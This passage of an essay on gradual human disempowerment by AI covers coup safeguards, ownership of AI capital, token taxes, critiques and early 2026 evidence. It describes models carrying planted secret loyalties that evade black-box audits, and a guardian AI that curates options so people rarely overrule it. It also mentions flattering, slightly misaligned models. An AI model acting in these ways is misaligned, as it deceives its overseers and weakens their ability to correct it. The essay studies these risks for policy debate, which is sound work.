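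One danger is that the agents could all make the same mistake. Suppose a million people split evenly on a question. If each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of misreading its user, the errors almost cancel out. But if the agents all use one company's model, and its bias flips 5 percent of the votes on one side, that side loses 47.5 percent to 52.5 percent.

Buterin's *d/acc* describes *deep funding*, a method of dividing money among public projects that leaves more of the judgment to people. Each juror answers a few randomly chosen questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to some result. Competing AI models then answer all the other questions, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. Jurors are asked small questions because people are bad at judging large quantities. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds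 and about the same to save 200,000.

These designs are for online communities, and there is little evidence that they would work for a country. A good advocate also needs someone who has to listen. If the council no longer depends on residents, even many well-written letters about the library may not change its decision.

### Safeguards against coups

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs other people to obey. In August 1991, coup leaders sent troops into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of AI-directed drones might carry out such an attack. Safeguards against AI-enabled coups would restore this check by making military AI refuse unlawful orders and ensuring that it has no hidden loyalty to one person or group.

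Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want developers to protect every stage of an AI system's development and use against secret changes of this kind. They also propose a center where AI companies and US security agencies could share information about threats. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that testing a model's behavior rarely exposed a loyalty that researchers had planted, while inspecting the training data worked much better.

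People can misuse the safeguards too. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* warns that leaders could use the danger of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

A coup has an attacker, so preventing one is a normal task for defense. Preventing coups would keep a gradual loss of influence from ending in a sudden seizure of power. But an AI that obeys the law would also enforce a properly passed law that made elections less frequent. Coup safeguards therefore don't address the lawful steps by which Kulveit and colleagues argue people could lose influence.

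### Owning a share of AI

Wide ownership directly addresses the fourth step, because people who own part of the AI economy still have money to spend or withhold. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

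Who owns the capital matters a great deal. Suppose a country's total income is 100 units, of which 60 are wages and 40 are returns on capital. The poorer half of households earn 15 units in wages and 1 more from owning 2.5 percent of the capital, about the share they own in the United States. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger and all income goes to owners of capital, the poorer half's income rises from 16 units to 25, but their share of national income falls from 16 percent to 2.5 percent. To keep their old share, they would have to own 16 percent of the capital.

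A *token tax* would spread the gains by charging companies for the units of text their AI systems process. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should adopt one soon, before they lose their incentive to do so. It compares the danger to that in states that depend on oil, such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends heavily on its citizens. Saudi Arabia is still a useful warning, because its people share in the country's wealth but have little say in how the country is run.

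The wider evidence on oil is disputed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no evidence that relying more on oil made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. If AI profits affect politics the way oil revenue does, countries would do best to settle who owns those profits while voters are still powerful.

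### How strong defense could make it worse

AI guards could become hard to overrule because they work well. Suppose an intruder needs one minute to steal a hospital's records, but a person needs ten minutes to approve the guard's response. Hospitals that let the guard act alone suffer fewer thefts, so insurers charge them less, and other hospitals do the same. Within a few years, most of the employees who knew enough to overrule the guard have retired.

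*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same cycle in government. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they need to challenge its decisions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that companies that stop hiring junior staff will later have no experts, because experts start as juniors.

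*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition between AI systems, a single guardian AI whose only aim is human welfare could leave people with authority in name only. Being overruled hinders an AI's pursuit of its goal, whatever that goal is. The AI might therefore act so that people rarely want to overrule it, for instance by showing them only the options it expects them to accept.

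Strong defenses could also free rulers from needing their citizens for security. Buterin's example of Switzerland can support this worry as well as his own view. Mountains helped the Swiss resist invaders, but so did armed citizens, whom no government could easily ignore. If a few officers could hold the same mountain passes with drones, Switzerland would be just as hard to invade, but its government would need the Swiss less. If AI could also watch everyone, the government would have less to fear from its citizens.

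This objection applies mainly to AI-operated defenses that a government or company controls. A respirator stored at home, for example, gives nobody power over its owner. So the passive defenses that need the least trust in AI also weaken human influence the least.

### What the critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects power to concentrate in a few hands rather than everyone losing it. It accepts that a state might neglect citizens whose work it no longer needs. But it doubts that the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies would lose power too if their AI systems were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to make a deal with each other. The paper's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by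 misaligned AI.

For most people, though, the difference is small. If fifty people keep their influence and eight billion lose theirs, defenses against terrorists and rogue AI will have protected a society in which almost nobody has a say. Warnings may also achieve less than the critique suggests, because the leaders of AI companies have themselves called for restraint while continuing to race.

The critique also tries to give the strongest version of the theory it attacks. In this version, about 20 companies make leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The models don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who object use AI less, so they earn less and own a shrinking part of the economy. The critique calls this version more convincing than expected, but argues that such slight misalignment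 probably would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at the time.

It would therefore postpone most work on the problem. A gradual change gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, and handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be wise anyway. But while people waited, they would also be losing their power to respond, and they would be least able to act by the time they saw the problem clearly.

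Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's strong protections for workers may soften the shock, while China's government can control how companies use AI. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before the technology exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity."

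Resistance makes a large difference in the toy model. If the public wins back 15 percent of its lost influence each year, the losses level off at 40 points instead of reaching 100.

But resistance often depends on power that AI would take away. The Luddites lost, partly because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months, because the studios still needed writers. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced would cost their former employers nothing. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to expect people to resist, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed if they start late.

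### Early signs in 2026

The data so far show that people use AI widely, but not that they have lost much influence. Banerjee and Aarne report that more than 60 percent of US federal employees now use AI every day. These employees could be handing over decisions to AI, or only using it to write emails faster.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It counted cases where the AI might distort someone's view of reality, replace their values with its own judgments, or lead them to act against those values, but not ordinary deference, such as following an AI's advice on fixing a tap. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though they became more common over time. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people may welcome the change.

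*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* found in May that AI-written software still depended heavily on people to check and maintain it. The second step was therefore incomplete even in programming, a field AI has changed a great deal.

There are also signs of resistance. Jedlička cites hunger strikes, union bargaining over AI, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. None of these has been large enough to stop the spread of AI.

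### Testing the theory in a city

Data centers already provide more than a third of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia. If the theory is right, officials in places like this should side with residents less often as that share rises. Loudoun is a small piece of evidence against the theory, because its elected board stopped approving new data centers automatically in 2025 after many residents complained. Researchers could compare how often officials in hundreds of counties did what most residents wanted before and after data centers arrived.

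The same records could show whether power is concentrating among fewer people or whether humans are losing it altogether. If wealthy owners keep getting what they want while everyone else has less influence, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is right. If owners also start to lose influence, and decisions increasingly follow AI systems' recommendations regardless of what any group of people wants, Kulveit and colleagues' stronger claim becomes much more plausible.

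Cities could also practice taking decisions back from AI. Once a year, a council would choose one service that AI runs, order a change the AI advised against, and record how long the change took and what it cost. If such a change takes a month in 2027 and still takes a month in 2032, the council is in charge, however much of the work AI does. If it takes a year by 2032, or the council gives up, the city should start training people to do that work again while some of the old staff can still teach them.
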